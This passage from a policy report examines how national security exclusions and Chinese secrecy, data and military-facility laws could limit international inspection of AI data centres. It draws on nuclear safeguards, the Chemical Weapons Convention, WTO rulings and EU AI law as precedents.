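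*Alibaba.* Several military requests have named Alibaba's Qwen models. In January 2026, for example, the PLA sought servers for a command system that could run both Qwen and DeepSeek. In June the Pentagon added Alibaba to its 1260H list of "Chinese military companies". It cited Alibaba's affiliation with China's industry ministry and the state-owned assets commission (China Money Network, *Alibaba Sues U.S. Government to Remove It from ‘Chinese Military Company’ List*, 2026). Neither affiliation is a contract with the PLA. Alibaba has sued to be removed from the list, and its spokesperson told the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that it was neither a military company "nor part of any military-civil fusion strategy" (*Alibaba sues US defense department over 1260H tag*, 2026).

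*Moonshot.* There is much less evidence about Moonshot. In May 2026 the PLA invited comments on a project to develop software and AI agents on an internal network. The PLA named Moonshot's Kimi models, DeepSeek, Qwen and models from another Chinese developer, MiniMax. All four had to work without any outside connection, so the PLA would not need Moonshot's servers and might not need its help.

*Zhipu.* Zhipu is the only one of the seven facing a recent, specific allegation of contact with a military unit. Its GLM models appeared in an October 2024 request for a military office network, and the PLA wanted to be able to adapt them. That alone would put Zhipu in much the same position as Moonshot. But in November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published a joint report with an annex on Zhipu and the PLA Cyberspace Force. According to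 IANS, people associated with the force's 1st Bureau had visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August. The bureau's work is thought to include cyber espionage.

The committees had only "moderate confidence" that the visits showed a channel between the bureau and the company, and they did not say what the visitors discussed. Zhipu's latest open-weight model is unusually good at hacking. The committees cite an American developer's finding that it could build complete cyberattack tools by itself, at a level comparable to Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview. The bureau could have downloaded this model without a visit, so the visitors may have wanted technical help or an unreleased version. They could also have come for a sales demonstration or an inspection. Zhipu is more likely than the other six to have a current working relationship with the PLA, but the public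 evidence does not establish one.

Four of Zhipu's founders previously worked on an AI project partly funded by an institute that MI5, Britain's domestic security service, considers close to Chinese intelligence, according to Seyfferth (2026), a German summary of *Bloomberg*'s reporting. This link through the founders' research is little evidence of what Zhipu does for the armed forces today.

*Baidu.* Baidu's joint laboratory with CETC reportedly worked on military command and is the most direct institutional tie to the defence industry among the seven. CETC won the most contracts of any company in the Georgetown data. But the evidence for the laboratory is at least five years old and does not show what Baidu is doing now. Baidu is also on the Pentagon's list and has called its inclusion baseless.

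*Tencent.* No Tencent model appears in the requests described above. The 2023–24 requests do mention WeChat, Tencent's messaging app, but as something the PLA wanted to monitor. In one, the PLA asked for an AI tool that could scan people's posts, and in another, for software that could search payment data on phones for signs of gambling. Probasco and colleagues could not always tell whether the targets were soldiers or civilians. Neither request shows that Tencent was helping. If the PLA had easy access to Tencent's own records, it would presumably have had less need to buy these tools.

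*Huawei.* Huawei's clearest connection to the Chinese military is through Shanxi 100 Trust, which builds its computing equipment mainly around Huawei's Kunpeng processors and Ascend AI chips. 100 Trust has sold AI hardware to the PLA and other defence customers under contracts worth tens of millions of yuan. Nvidia spokesman John Rizzo also said that the PLA specifically seeks Huawei's chips in its procurement documents, according to The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says*. Nvidia has an interest in arguing that the PLA has other suppliers, because it wants to sell more chips in China, but the 100 Trust contracts support his claim. Huawei can sell chips through another company without doing any secret work at its own data centres.

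### How much computing power the PLA buys

The PLA has also tried to buy American chips. Analysts at WireScreen, a data company, examined more than 3,800 military tenders from 2019 to 2025 and found 540 requests for specific chip models, according to The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls*. Nearly half were for Nvidia's A100 and A800, both under American export controls.

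The quantities of American chips appear to be small. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen H100s to run DeepSeek and Qwen models in research on radar and infrared signatures. Sixteen H100s is also the most hardware that Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep outside a monitored facility. Rizzo said that advanced AI systems typically run on 100,000 chips or more, and The New York Times reported that the PLA's requests in the WireScreen analysis fell far short of that. McFaul and Bresnick caution that public documents cannot show the full scale of the PLA's use of American chips, and classified purchases might be much larger.

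Some military work may also run on civilian computers. In July 2024 a PLA unit asked for 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer, which equals running about 1,100 processor cores continuously for a year. It required the supplier to offer Nvidia V100 or A100 chips. If the supplier was a commercial data centre, inspectors there would find military and civilian jobs on the same machines.

McFaul and Bresnick believe that commercial developers, rather than the government, train China's most capable models. If they are right, the PLA can run its best language models on fairly few chips of its own, while most of the computing used to train those models happens in civilian data centres.

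## How Chinese law could close a facility to inspectors

The Chinese government could use existing laws to keep inspectors out of a privately owned data centre. Officials could classify information held there as a state secret, restrict the data the company may show to foreigners, or place the building in a protected zone. The company would have few ways to object, and a foreign inspectorate almost none.

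Most of these laws apply to a file, a database or a room, so officials would usually have to take further steps to close a whole building.

### A wide definition of security

Article 2 of the 2015 National Security Law defines national security as the relative absence of threats to the state's power, sovereignty, unity and territory, the people's welfare, sustainable economic and social development, and other major national interests. Foreign access to a leading AI company's computers could plausibly threaten several of these. But the law contains no procedure for closing a building, so officials would cite it as the reason and act under a more specific law.

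China's official concept of security is still expanding. In April 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued regulations that made supply-chain management a core part of national security, according to Yu, Jiang and Jia in *China Upgrades Regulations on Industrial & Supply Chain Security*. But Beijing often prefers discretion to a general ban. Qiao-Franco, Creemers and colleagues found that its export controls on research rely on flexible tools that let the government keep exchanges open where they serve its goals. With similar discretion over inspections, it could admit inspectors to one data centre and refuse them at another.

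### State secrets and work secrets

The National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets*, last revised in 2024, defines state secrets as matters with "a vital bearing on national security and interests" that officials have identified through legal procedures and that only a limited number of people may know. They can concern defence, the economy, or science and technology, and the national secrecy department may add other matters.

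The head of each organisation that handles secrets, or someone the head appoints, classifies information within limits that higher authorities set. NPC Observer's *Law on Guarding State Secrets* (2024) also covers organisations that lack the authority to classify. If one of them thinks it has produced a secret, it must protect the material first and then ask a higher body to classify it. Information can therefore be restricted before anyone entitled to classify it has looked at it.

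A company can also acquire state secrets without classifying anything itself. If it carries out work that someone else has classified, it must protect any resulting secrets at the same level, which the state secrecy bureau's 2025 rules call *derivative classification*. Where conditions allow, organisations may mark exactly which points in a document are secret, but they do not have to. *Message From The Revisions To The Law On Guarding State Secrets* (2024), by the Chinese law firm Global Law Office, warns that without such marks, someone could claim that everything linked to a secret is secret too.

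A company manager could not decide alone to show an inspector a classified log, because state rules govern any transfer of secrets to foreigners. Under the Criminal Law, an employee who illegally gives secrets to a foreign organisation can face life imprisonment. Secrecy officials can also order a company to stop using equipment or premises from which secrets might leak.

If an organisation disputes whether something is secret, the national or provincial secrecy department decides. These departments must also have wrongful classifications corrected, and officials who classify too much can face discipline if the consequences are serious. All of these checks operate inside the Chinese state, so an inspectorate could not count on a neutral ruling. WilmerHale's *China Revised the State Secrets Law* (2024) points to the Party's leadership of secrecy work and to the discretion that the law's vague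 wording leaves to officials.

The 2024 revision also added a provision on *work secrets*, a looser category. These are matters that an organisation produces or obtains in carrying out its functions that are not state secrets but would have "certain adverse effects" if leaked. An earlier draft referred to specific harms, such as obstructing the organisation's work or damaging the public interest, but the legislature replaced these with the vaguer phrase and left the details to separate rules.

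It is unclear how far the category of work secrets extends to private companies. Geopolitechs' *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* notes that the concept was already in China's 2005 Civil Servant Law, and treats work secrets as mainly a matter for government bodies and related organisations. That is probably right for a developer that does no secret work, which could not simply label its own training records as work secrets. But a regulator might treat safety-test results that the developer had filed with it as work secrets, and tell the developer not to share them.

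### Limits on data and technical tests

The 2021 Data Security Law applies even to information that nobody has classified. It covers any record of information, which would include model weights and training logs. The law defines *core data* as data related to national security, the lifelines of the economy, important aspects of people's lives or major public interests, and requires organisations to handle them under stricter controls. The next category down is *important data*, which government departments list in catalogues for their own regions and industries. A company that violates the core-data rules can be fined up to 10 million yuan, about $1.5 million, and lose its business licence.

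Article 36 of China's Data Security Law bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. A treaty inspectorate is arguably neither, so the article might not apply. Beijing could avoid that argument by designating the data as "important", since companies generally need a government security assessment before sending such data abroad. If officials open a national security review of the company's data handling, their decision is final.

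Recent rules give officials more opportunities to make such designations. Bird & Bird's *An In-depth Analysis of China's Network Data Security Regime* describes a regulation on important data that took effect in January 2025. Under a measure in force since August 2026, companies that handle important data must assess their risks every year, and regulators may check how they do so. Beijing might therefore know well before an inspection which of a developer's files it wanted to withhold.

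A data centre could also count as *critical information infrastructure*, meaning networks and systems whose failure or data leaks could seriously harm national security or the public interest. CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), a translation that includes the October 2025 amendments, lists industries such as energy, finance and telecommunications but does not limit the category to them. The State Council's *Regulations on the Security Protection of Critical Information Infrastructure* (2021) add the defence industry. The regulator for each industry decides which systems qualify and notifies their operators.

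The operator must then check the backgrounds of key staff and keep important data in China. Nobody may probe the system for weaknesses without permission from the authorities or the operator. These rules do not bar visitors from the building, but inspectors would need to do more than tour it, and Beijing could object to the software or monitoring devices they wanted to connect.

### The risk to people who answer questions

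The revised Counter-Espionage Law, in force since July 2023, could make a visit useless even if the facility let inspectors in. The law already defined espionage to include illegally obtaining state secrets or intelligence for a foreign organisation. The revision added other documents, data, materials and items "related to national security and interests". State security officers investigate suspected cases and can examine people's electronic devices.

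An engineer could reasonably fear that this wording covers explaining a training run to an American inspector. The engineer could appeal against an administrative penalty, first to the authorities and then in court, but secrecy officials would decide whether the information was a state secret or intelligence. Early inspections would rely heavily on staff interviews, and few Chinese employees would speak freely unless an agreement protected them from prosecution for these conversations.

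### Closing the building itself

Only the rules on military facilities are designed to keep people out of a place. The National People's Congress' *Law on the Protection of Military Installations* (2021) defines a military installation as a building, site or piece of equipment that the state uses "directly for military purposes". These include command posts and military information infrastructure, and the State Council and the Central Military Commission may add more. Outsiders need permission to enter or photograph the zones around the more important installations. Guards can remove intruders by force and, in serious cases, detain them.

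Designating a permanent zone on land usually takes a provincial government and a senior military command, but a county government and a regiment-level military body can designate a temporary zone around a temporary installation that the military needs for a mission. They must report the zone to their superiors and announce it publicly, but the law does not require them to wait for approval. Local officials could perhaps create one after an inspector requests access and before the inspector arrives.

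These powers would be hard to use on a commercial data centre because those in charge of a military installation may not use it for non-military purposes, except in emergencies such as rescue work. The law provides for shared military and civilian use of airfields, harbours and docks, but not of data centres. If officials declared a chatbot company's entire data centre a military installation, the company would have trouble explaining why it was still serving customers there.

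A related set of rules covers defence-industry facilities and may be easier to apply to a private company. Article 70 extends relevant parts of the law to facilities for researching, producing, testing or storing "important weapons and equipment". The State Council and the Central Military Commission draw up the list of these facilities. New regulations, in force since 15 September 2025, explicitly include data centres and prohibit unauthorised entry to the protection zones around listed facilities, according to Xinhua's *Xi signs order on protection of military-industrial facilities* (2025). According to a Chinese summary of the regulations, officials can also control activity outside the zone, and the organisation that runs the facility must assess its security risks.

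A 2017 draft of these rules gives some idea of how widely officials might apply them. It covered facilities, including temporary ones, that any enterprise with defence research or production tasks used for important weapons. The final regulations may be narrower. Even under the draft, a facility had to appear in a catalogue approved by the country's top civilian and military authorities, so a local manager could not close a building to inspectors merely by mentioning a defence customer.

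A company would struggle to challenge a military designation in court. China's Administrative Litigation Law bars courts from hearing suits over acts of state in areas such as defence and foreign affairs, and a judge would probably treat the designation as an act of state.

### Two readings of the National Intelligence Law

Article 7 of the 2017 National Intelligence Law requires all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work "in accordance with law", and to protect any secrets they learn about that work. American officials often cite the article as proof that every Chinese company is an arm of the state.

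The duty to assist intelligence agencies under China's National Intelligence Law has no exception for private companies, and Article 14 allows the agencies to request the help they need. Under Article 17, officers can commandeer premises and install equipment there when their work requires it. Anyone who obstructs them can face up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution in serious cases. No independent court is likely to stop an agency that asks for too much.

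On the narrower reading, Article 7 is a general duty to help with lawful intelligence work when asked. It does not turn a company's ordinary business into intelligence work or authorise every demand. Article 8 requires agencies to act lawfully and protect the rights of individuals and organisations. In 2018 Huawei gave American regulators an opinion from the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, which argued that this law and others did not empower officials to make equipment manufacturers install backdoors. Huawei stood to benefit from that conclusion, but the law's text does support a distinction between helping with a particular request and working for the state all the time.

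On the broader reading, a duty to help is enough to make a company part of the intelligence services, so an exclusion for intelligence organisations would cover every company in China. On the narrower reading, China could exclude only a company, room or project that was actually doing secret intelligence work.

The narrower reading is the better basis for an exclusion, because a company that might receive a request in the future does not yet have an intelligence secret to protect. The broader reading better predicts what would happen if an agency insisted. Under that reading, if officers had taken over part of a data centre, the manager might have a legal duty to conceal the reason for refusing entry, and inspectors could not then tell an honest refusal from a false one.

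### How a small defence tenant could close a data centre

Suppose the imaginary data centre with 20,000 chips is in Chongqing, in south-western China, and rents 500 of them to a defence institute. The institute uses them to train a model that recognises submarines in sonar recordings. The company uses the other 19,500 for its chatbot.

1. *The data arrive already classified.* The Central Military Commission has decided what kinds of naval information are secret, and the institute has classified its recordings accordingly. It signs a secrecy agreement with the company. The chatbot remains an ordinary commercial product.

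2. *The company separates the 500 chips.* Nobody may process state secrets on an unclassified computer system, so the company has to build a separate system that meets secrecy standards and passes an official check. It puts the chips in a locked room, which becomes a key secrecy site under the State Secrets Law. Inspectors have lost access to 500 chips, or 2.5 per cent of the total.

3. *Secrecy spreads to the records.* The sonar model is secret because the company produced it from secret recordings. Officials might also classify the room's power use, since it shows when the navy's project is active. If the building has one electricity meter, they might then withhold the readings for all 20,000 chips. Inspectors could still count the other 19,500 but could not use the power data to check what they had done.

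4. *Officials restrict the surroundings.* The State Security Bureau in Chongqing could propose a control zone around the secret room. Under Chongqing's 2022 rules, these zones can surround the core secret areas of defence research units, and the city government must approve them. Officials then vet building projects, transfers and leases inside the zone for security risks. This does not itself ban visitors, but it might prevent a foreign inspectorate from renting an office or constructing a monitoring station there. Secrecy officials could go further and order the company to stop using parts of the building where they thought secrets might leak.

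5. *Beijing lists the whole building.* The authorities decide that the sonar model is research on important naval equipment and list the data centre as an important military-industrial facility. If they draw the protection zone around the outer wall, inspectors lose access to all 20,000 chips.

The first two steps follow almost automatically from renting chips for secret work. The third depends on how carefully officials separate secret information from the rest, and the last two happen only if officials decide that protecting the room is not enough. The secrecy law makes a narrow exclusion easier in one respect, because the company must keep the navy's work on separate machines. Inspectors could ask to see where the separate system ends, even if they could not see what it was doing.

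Officials might still have an honest reason to close more of the building. Staff, cables and cooling equipment may serve both parts, and a skilled inspector could learn something about the secret project from the other part. But closing more of the building would equally allow the company to hide a prohibited training run on the other 19,500 chips. These laws do not require officials to show a foreign inspector that they closed only as much of the building as the secret required.

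### Whether a treaty could override these laws

China could reply that it would change its rules to comply with an agreement. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which China has joined, a state cannot use its domestic law to excuse breaking a treaty. China could pass an implementing law that gave inspectors a right of entry and protected employees who answered their questions.

Chinese law might not need to change much to admit inspectors. Officials can already approve visits to military zones and allow foreigners to receive state secrets, and Article 36 of the Data Security Law directs them to handle foreign requests in accordance with China's treaties. The State Secrets Law also protects information that China has promised another country to keep confidential, so Beijing could use it to protect inspectors' findings.

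Article 31 of China's 2023 Foreign Relations Law states that carrying out a treaty must not harm the country's sovereignty, security or public interests. An official who wanted to refuse an inspection could cite that article even if the treaty had no national security exclusion. The refusal might still breach the treaty, but it would have a basis in Chinese law. A Chinese law implementing the treaty would therefore have to specify who could refuse entry and how quickly a higher authority had to review the refusal.

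China has accepted foreign inspectors before, including at nuclear and chemical sites. A dispute over company audits shows how it can do so without rewriting its main secrecy laws. For more than a decade, Beijing cited secrecy and sovereignty in refusing full access to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the American regulator that inspects the auditors of listed companies. A 2020 American law then threatened to end US trading in the shares of Chinese companies whose auditors the board could not inspect. The two sides reached an agreement in August 2022, and the board sent more than 30 staff to Hong Kong to examine audit files and interview the auditors. That December, it announced that it had complete access for the first time.

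Two months later, Chinese regulators changed their secrecy rules for overseas listings, dropping a requirement that Chinese officials lead on-site inspections. The legislature did not have to amend the State Secrets Law. But Beijing agreed only when well over 100 companies risked losing access to American investors, and the inspections took place in Hong Kong rather than on the mainland. Two weeks before the deal, five large state-owned companies had announced plans to leave the New York Stock Exchange, a move that would eventually put their audit files beyond the American regulator's reach. An AI developer could not escape an inspection agreement by delisting its shares, but it might similarly keep its most sensitive work from inspectors by moving it into an excluded building.

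## How existing treaties word their exclusions

China's laws give officials many ways to refuse an inspector. A treaty can specify whether they may refuse, who judges their reasons and what happens after a refusal. Nuclear-armed states decide for themselves what nuclear inspectors may see. The Chemical Weapons Convention opens even military bases to inspection but lets the host cover equipment unrelated to chemical weapons. Trade law lets a government claim a national security exception but allows outsiders to review whether the claim is plausible.

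### Why nuclear-armed states could insist on an exclusion

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, treats its members unequally. Most have promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and must accept *safeguards* on all their nuclear material. Under these safeguards, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) measures material, checks records and carries out inspections to detect whether any material has gone missing from civilian use. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China already had nuclear weapons, and the treaty requires no safeguards from them.

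Countries without nuclear weapons feared that inspections under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty would disrupt their nuclear industries and expose trade secrets, while their American competitors would face no inspections. In 1967 President Lyndon Johnson therefore promised to open American nuclear facilities to inspection too, except those with national security significance. The other four nuclear-armed states later made their own offers. These commitments were key to winning support for the treaty, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Overview of the IAEA Safeguards Regime* (2008), a guide for American companies.

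The five nuclear-weapon states could attach conditions because they accepted IAEA inspections voluntarily. Other countries already knew that the United States had nuclear weapons and wanted its facilities inspected for the sake of fairness, so a partial inspection gave them most of what they wanted.

### The American wording

The US safeguards agreement took effect in 1980 and exempts facilities of "direct national security significance". In 1991 the world learned that Iraq had hidden a nuclear weapons programme from the IAEA, which responded by drafting a Model Additional Protocol. States that adopt it declare more of their nuclear activities and accept visits at short notice, usually 24 hours. The United States accepted the full text and added an exclusion.

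The US Additional Protocol with the IAEA has been in force since January 2009. Under Article 1.b, the United States need not apply it where doing so would give the agency access to "activities with direct national security significance to the United States" or to associated locations and information. The wording appears in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guide, *Additional Protocol to the U.S. – IAEA Safeguards Agreement*.

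The protocol does not say what makes significance "direct", and the United States has sole discretion to decide. It can invoke the exclusion without giving reasons to the IAEA or other countries, as *A Comparison of the Additional Protocols of the Five Nuclear Weapon States* (Uribe, Sandoval and colleagues, 2009) points out. The paper, by staff at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, also notes that the clause could in theory block these visits entirely.

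American officials rarely need to turn inspectors away, because they can leave an excluded location out of the US declaration to the IAEA. The agency can generally visit only declared locations, so it may never learn that the excluded one exists. It can ask to take environmental samples elsewhere, but the United States has said it will refuse if the visit would expose sensitive work, and the inspectors cannot appeal a refusal.

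Article 1.c offers an alternative, *managed access*, which means inspection under agreed limits that protect secrets but still let inspectors answer a specific question. The host might remove papers from offices, cover equipment and log off computers, or in exceptional cases let only one inspector into a room. Managed access suits a building where civilian nuclear work goes on beside something secret.

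Congress then limited the access the president could offer. Under the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse* title, nobody may declare or open to inspection any current or former Defense or Energy Department site of direct national security significance. Congress also barred environmental sampling unless the president first reports to it that the sampling would help the IAEA detect secret activities in a country without nuclear weapons, a condition that setting a good example does not meet.

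### How the Pentagon closes a contractor's site

The Department of Defense interprets "direct" broadly. Its *Application of the National Security Exclusion* (2019), an instruction to staff, covers any building or land that the department owns, leases, funds or uses, or once did, if it is associated with national security or homeland defence. Supply, maintenance and personnel count as well as weapons research. A private facility can also qualify if it is so close to a defence site that visiting it would give inspectors access to that site.

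Suppose an American company makes uranium enrichment equipment and also has a Pentagon contract. The protocol requires it to report the enrichment work to the US government, so it tells the program manager, the official who runs its defence contract. Under DFARS's *National security exclusion*, part of the Pentagon's purchasing rules, the manager can either assess whether inspectors could come in and under what precautions, or send the relevant treaty office a written justification for excluding the site.

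Before the IAEA sees any of the declarations that civilian agencies have collected, the armed services and other parts of the Pentagon also review them. They have 60 days to name any that would expose defence work. An official called the nuclear treaty manager checks their requests and sends a combined list to the Commerce Department, which compiles the national declaration.

Reviewers who lack the information they need must exclude the site until they get it. Similarly, if American officials disagree about whether to allow something and cannot settle the matter before the treaty deadline, the Pentagon representatives who accompany inspectors must apply the exclusion until the disagreement is resolved. A site already on the declaration can be removed whenever circumstances change, for a fixed period or indefinitely.

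The Department of Defense tells its staff to use managed access as far as possible before excluding anything, and to approve declarations that have no sensitive defence connection. Other departments can object to exclusions, but they are all part of the same government, and the site stays closed whenever time or information runs short. Officials can follow these rules in good faith and still exclude far more than the word "direct" suggests.

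### What China offered and what it left out

China's safeguards agreement, signed in 1988, has no equivalent of Article 1.b and does not need one. The official French text, the IAEA's *Accord du 20 septembre 1988 entre la République populaire de Chine* (1989), allows safeguards only at peaceful facilities that China designates. China supplies a list, to which it can add or remove facilities as it sees fit, and the IAEA chooses from that list. China may also withdraw nuclear material from a chosen facility, and safeguards on that material end once China has notified the IAEA.

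The agreement has some force over whatever remains on the list. If the IAEA cannot verify that safeguarded material is still where it should be, its governing board can tell China to fix the problem. If China does not do so within a reasonable time, the board can report China to the agency's members and the United Nations. China can take other disputes to arbitration if both sides agree, but not this finding. These powers do not help an inspector who objects that China never listed a building, because China had no duty to list it.

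China's Additional Protocol, in force since March 2002, excludes even more. Uribe and colleagues found that China limited its declarations to work done for or with countries that lack nuclear weapons, so it need not declare a purely domestic project. China also deleted all the articles on short-notice visits, including the one on managed access, which was unnecessary without such visits. Russia deleted them too, and added an exclusion for anything that would harm its security or "national interest", a looser phrase than the American one.

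In April 2026 China reported that it had submitted 30 facilities for safeguards, including power reactors, research reactors and an enrichment plant (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, 2026). In 2024 the IAEA had safeguards in place at only two Chinese facilities, a power reactor and an enrichment plant, according to Hiroshima Prefecture (2026), which publishes a yearly survey of nuclear policy. In the United States, the IAEA had safeguards in place at only one facility, which was used for storage.

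These small numbers are poor evidence that either government has obstructed inspections, because the IAEA chooses the sites and has more reason to send inspectors to countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. The legal difference between the two agreements is still large. The US agreement covers all civilian nuclear facilities except those the government removes, so officials at least have to decide that a site is sensitive. China's agreement covers only the facilities it chooses to list. If an AI agreement copied the Chinese wording, Beijing could keep a data centre closed to inspectors without mentioning the military.

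### Chemical inspections on a military base

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, applies the same prohibition to every member, including the United States and China. It bans chemical weapons outright but allows military work that does not depend on poisoning people, so an air base can have many legitimate secrets. The convention has no general national security exclusion, and Article XXII forbids members to add one through reservations to its articles.

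Most inspections are routine visits to declared chemical plants, weapons stores and former weapons factories. But any member that suspects a violation can also request a *challenge inspection* at any place in another member's territory. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, sends the inspectors. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote.

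Suppose a member suspects that another member's air base is making nerve agent. The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before inspectors land. It must start recording the vehicles that leave the base no later than 12 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country, and must let them inside within 108 hours of their arrival. The inspectors then negotiate with the host over what they will see.

Under the chemical convention, the host can cover its radar equipment, log off its computers and restrict chemical analysis to showing only whether banned or controlled substances are present. It can also ask inspectors to pick a number of buildings at random instead of visiting them all. This protects most of the base, but the host cannot be sure that inspectors will miss a building where it is hiding something. Much of the American nuclear protocol's list of precautions repeats the convention's almost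 word for word, but the protocol omits random selection.

Under Article IX, the host has "the right and the obligation to make every reasonable effort to demonstrate its compliance". It may take "such measures as are necessary to protect national security", but it may not use them to conceal a violation. If it hides something from inspectors, it must try to address the suspicion of a violation another way, perhaps by lifting one corner of a cover or letting an inspector look into a room from the doorway.

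Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention cannot force their way into a site, but their final report must assess how much access and cooperation they received. The Executive Council then considers whether the host has broken the convention. Member states can restrict an offender's rights or take a serious case to the United Nations. A refusal therefore counts against the host, whereas Article 1.b of the US Additional Protocol on nuclear safeguards gives the United States the right to refuse.

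The 1998 US law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president deny any inspection that "may pose a threat to the national security interests of the United States". The convention does not give him this power, so using it could put the country in breach. The Senate also required that samples taken in the United States not be sent to foreign laboratories. No president is publicly known to have refused an inspection under the law, but these provisions show that when ratifying or implementing a treaty, a country can add exclusions that the treaty omits.

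China has hosted hundreds of OPCW inspections since 1997. Inspectors have visited its chemical plants, the former weapons facilities it declared and sites where Japan abandoned chemical weapons during the Second World War. This is good evidence that Beijing can tolerate regular foreign inspections of a huge commercial industry. It is weaker evidence about whether Beijing would tolerate inspections of secret military sites, because China knew in advance which kinds of places the inspectors would visit.

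In the first 28 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention, to 2025, no member requested a challenge inspection, the treaty's strongest tool. Even the United States did not request one, though the State Department repeatedly said in the 2020s that it could not certify China's compliance, citing Chinese research on toxins and drugs with possible weapons uses. A country that requests an inspection may have to reveal its intelligence, and looks foolish if inspectors find nothing. It may also expect the accused country to request one in return.

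Inspectors worked for years at US Army depots, watching the destruction of the American chemical weapons stockpile until it ended in 2023. Managed access has therefore worked on military property, but for weapons the owner had already admitted having. No one yet knows whether it would work at a base whose owner denied having any.

### When outsiders can review a security claim

Trade agreements also have to address security claims, because a government can call almost any import or export a threat. Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the main treaty on trade in goods, lets a member take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". The action must fall into one of a few categories, which include measures on trade carried on "directly or indirectly" to supply a military establishment and measures taken in time of war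 or another "emergency in international relations".

For decades governments disagreed about whether the words "which it considers" made the whole exception self-judging. A World Trade Organization (WTO) panel first ruled on the question in April 2019, in a case Ukraine brought against Russia. From 2016, Russia had restricted Ukrainian goods travelling across its territory to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Russia argued that it had invoked national security and that the panel had no authority to examine the matter further. The United States, which was not a party to the case, also argued that panels could not review such claims.

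The panel disagreed. It held that the existence of a war or emergency was a matter of fact, which the panel could decide for itself. Russia could decide what its essential security interests were, but it had to do so in good faith and explain them well enough to show that they were genuine. The further a situation was from armed conflict, the more a government would have to explain. The restrictions also had to be at least plausible as a way of protecting those interests, but Russia could judge for itself whether they were necessary.

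Russia won because the panel found that its relations with Ukraine since 2014 were an emergency, and that the restrictions were not so remote from that emergency as to be implausible. Neither side appealed. The ruling shows that a government can keep a real security defence even under limited review. A similar reviewer in an AI agreement might ask whether a military project existed and whether it could plausibly require closing a whole data centre, without asking what the project was for.

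A WTO panel can reject a weak claim to a security exception. In December 2022, panels ruled against American tariffs on steel and aluminium, in cases brought by China and three other members, because they found no emergency of the kind the exception required. The United States said the WTO had no authority to second-guess its security decisions and appealed in January 2023. The WTO's appeals body had been unable to hear cases since 2019, because the United States had blocked the appointment of its judges, so the rulings never became binding.

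China favoured outside review in that dispute, but it was the complainant. It would probably be less supportive if the reviewer were examining China's own decision to close a laboratory in Beijing.

The WTO process would also be too slow for inspectors. The panel in the Russian case took about two years, and a data centre can train several models in that time. An AI agreement would need a decision within days, and a rule for what happens to the data centre in the meantime.

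### Exemptions in European AI law

Two AI instruments already exempt defence and national security, though neither provides for international inspections. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, does not apply to AI systems that organisations sell or use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption applies "regardless of the type of entity", so it can cover a private contractor but may not cover a defence ministry that uses AI for a civilian purpose.

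The EU AI Act exempts purposes rather than organisations, and the exemption is fairly narrow because it covers only systems used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes. If a developer sells the same system to an army and to hospitals, the system has to meet the act's requirements. An army that buys a civilian system and uses it only for defence is exempt for that use, but the act still covers the seller for all other uses. If a military system is later used for civilian work, the act starts to apply.

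The act also leaves member states responsible for their own national security, so governments keep considerable discretion. But in a 2020 case about phone and internet data, the EU's Court of Justice held that a government could not avoid EU law merely by saying that a measure protected national security.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. The United States signed it that month. China took no part in the negotiations. A country that joins need not apply the convention to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", although those activities must still comply with international law and respect democratic institutions. The convention separately excludes all "matters relating to national defence".

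Like the EU's exclusion, the one in the Council of Europe's AI convention exempts activities and subjects instead of naming organisations, but its wording is much looser. A project can be "related to" national security while having mainly civilian customers. The convention does not say who decides whether the connection is close enough, and the government concerned will usually decide first. This matters less in a human rights convention without inspectors than it would in an agreement that depended on finding hidden training runs.

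### What would carry over to AI

The nuclear exclusions are the most misleading precedent for an AI agreement, though also the most tempting for Washington and Beijing, which have both accepted them for decades. Exempting weapons work does not weaken the American protocol, because the protocol places no limit on American nuclear weapons. An AI agreement would restrict the United States and China themselves, so an exemption for military training runs would leave out some of the activity it was meant to limit.

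Nuclear exclusions are also easier to apply because of the material they cover. Plutonium and enriched uranium give off radiation, inspectors can weigh them and track them between buildings, and few ordinary businesses need them. Even so, the Pentagon had to write elaborate rules for places where civilian and defence work meet. Computing is harder to separate along those lines because nearly every large company uses it.

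In the imaginary data centre from earlier, 500 of the 20,000 chips do navy work, and how an agreement would treat the building depends heavily on its wording. Under the Pentagon's definition, the navy "uses" the building, so all 20,000 chips could be off limits. The EU's word "exclusively" would probably exempt only the 500. Under the chemical convention's approach, inspectors could enter the whole building, but the navy could cover its screens and lock its files.

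The Chemical Weapons Convention is the closest model because it also regulates a technology that civilian industry uses widely. Its inspectors can often test whether a banned chemical is present without learning anything else. The counterpart in AI would be a check that reports only whether the chips took part in a training run above the agreed limit.

But a finished training run leaves no trace on a chip comparable to the residues that chemicals leave on walls and in drains. A host with 108 hours to prepare could delete its records and switch the chips to innocuous work. Guards who searched every departing lorry would not detect the model's weights being sent out through a cable. Managed access to a data centre would therefore depend on devices that had been recording the chips' work before anyone became suspicious. Baker and colleagues found that many of these devices do not exist yet.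 Until they do, checking compliance with a narrow exclusion for military uses will be much harder than writing one.

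## How Washington decides which Chinese firms are military

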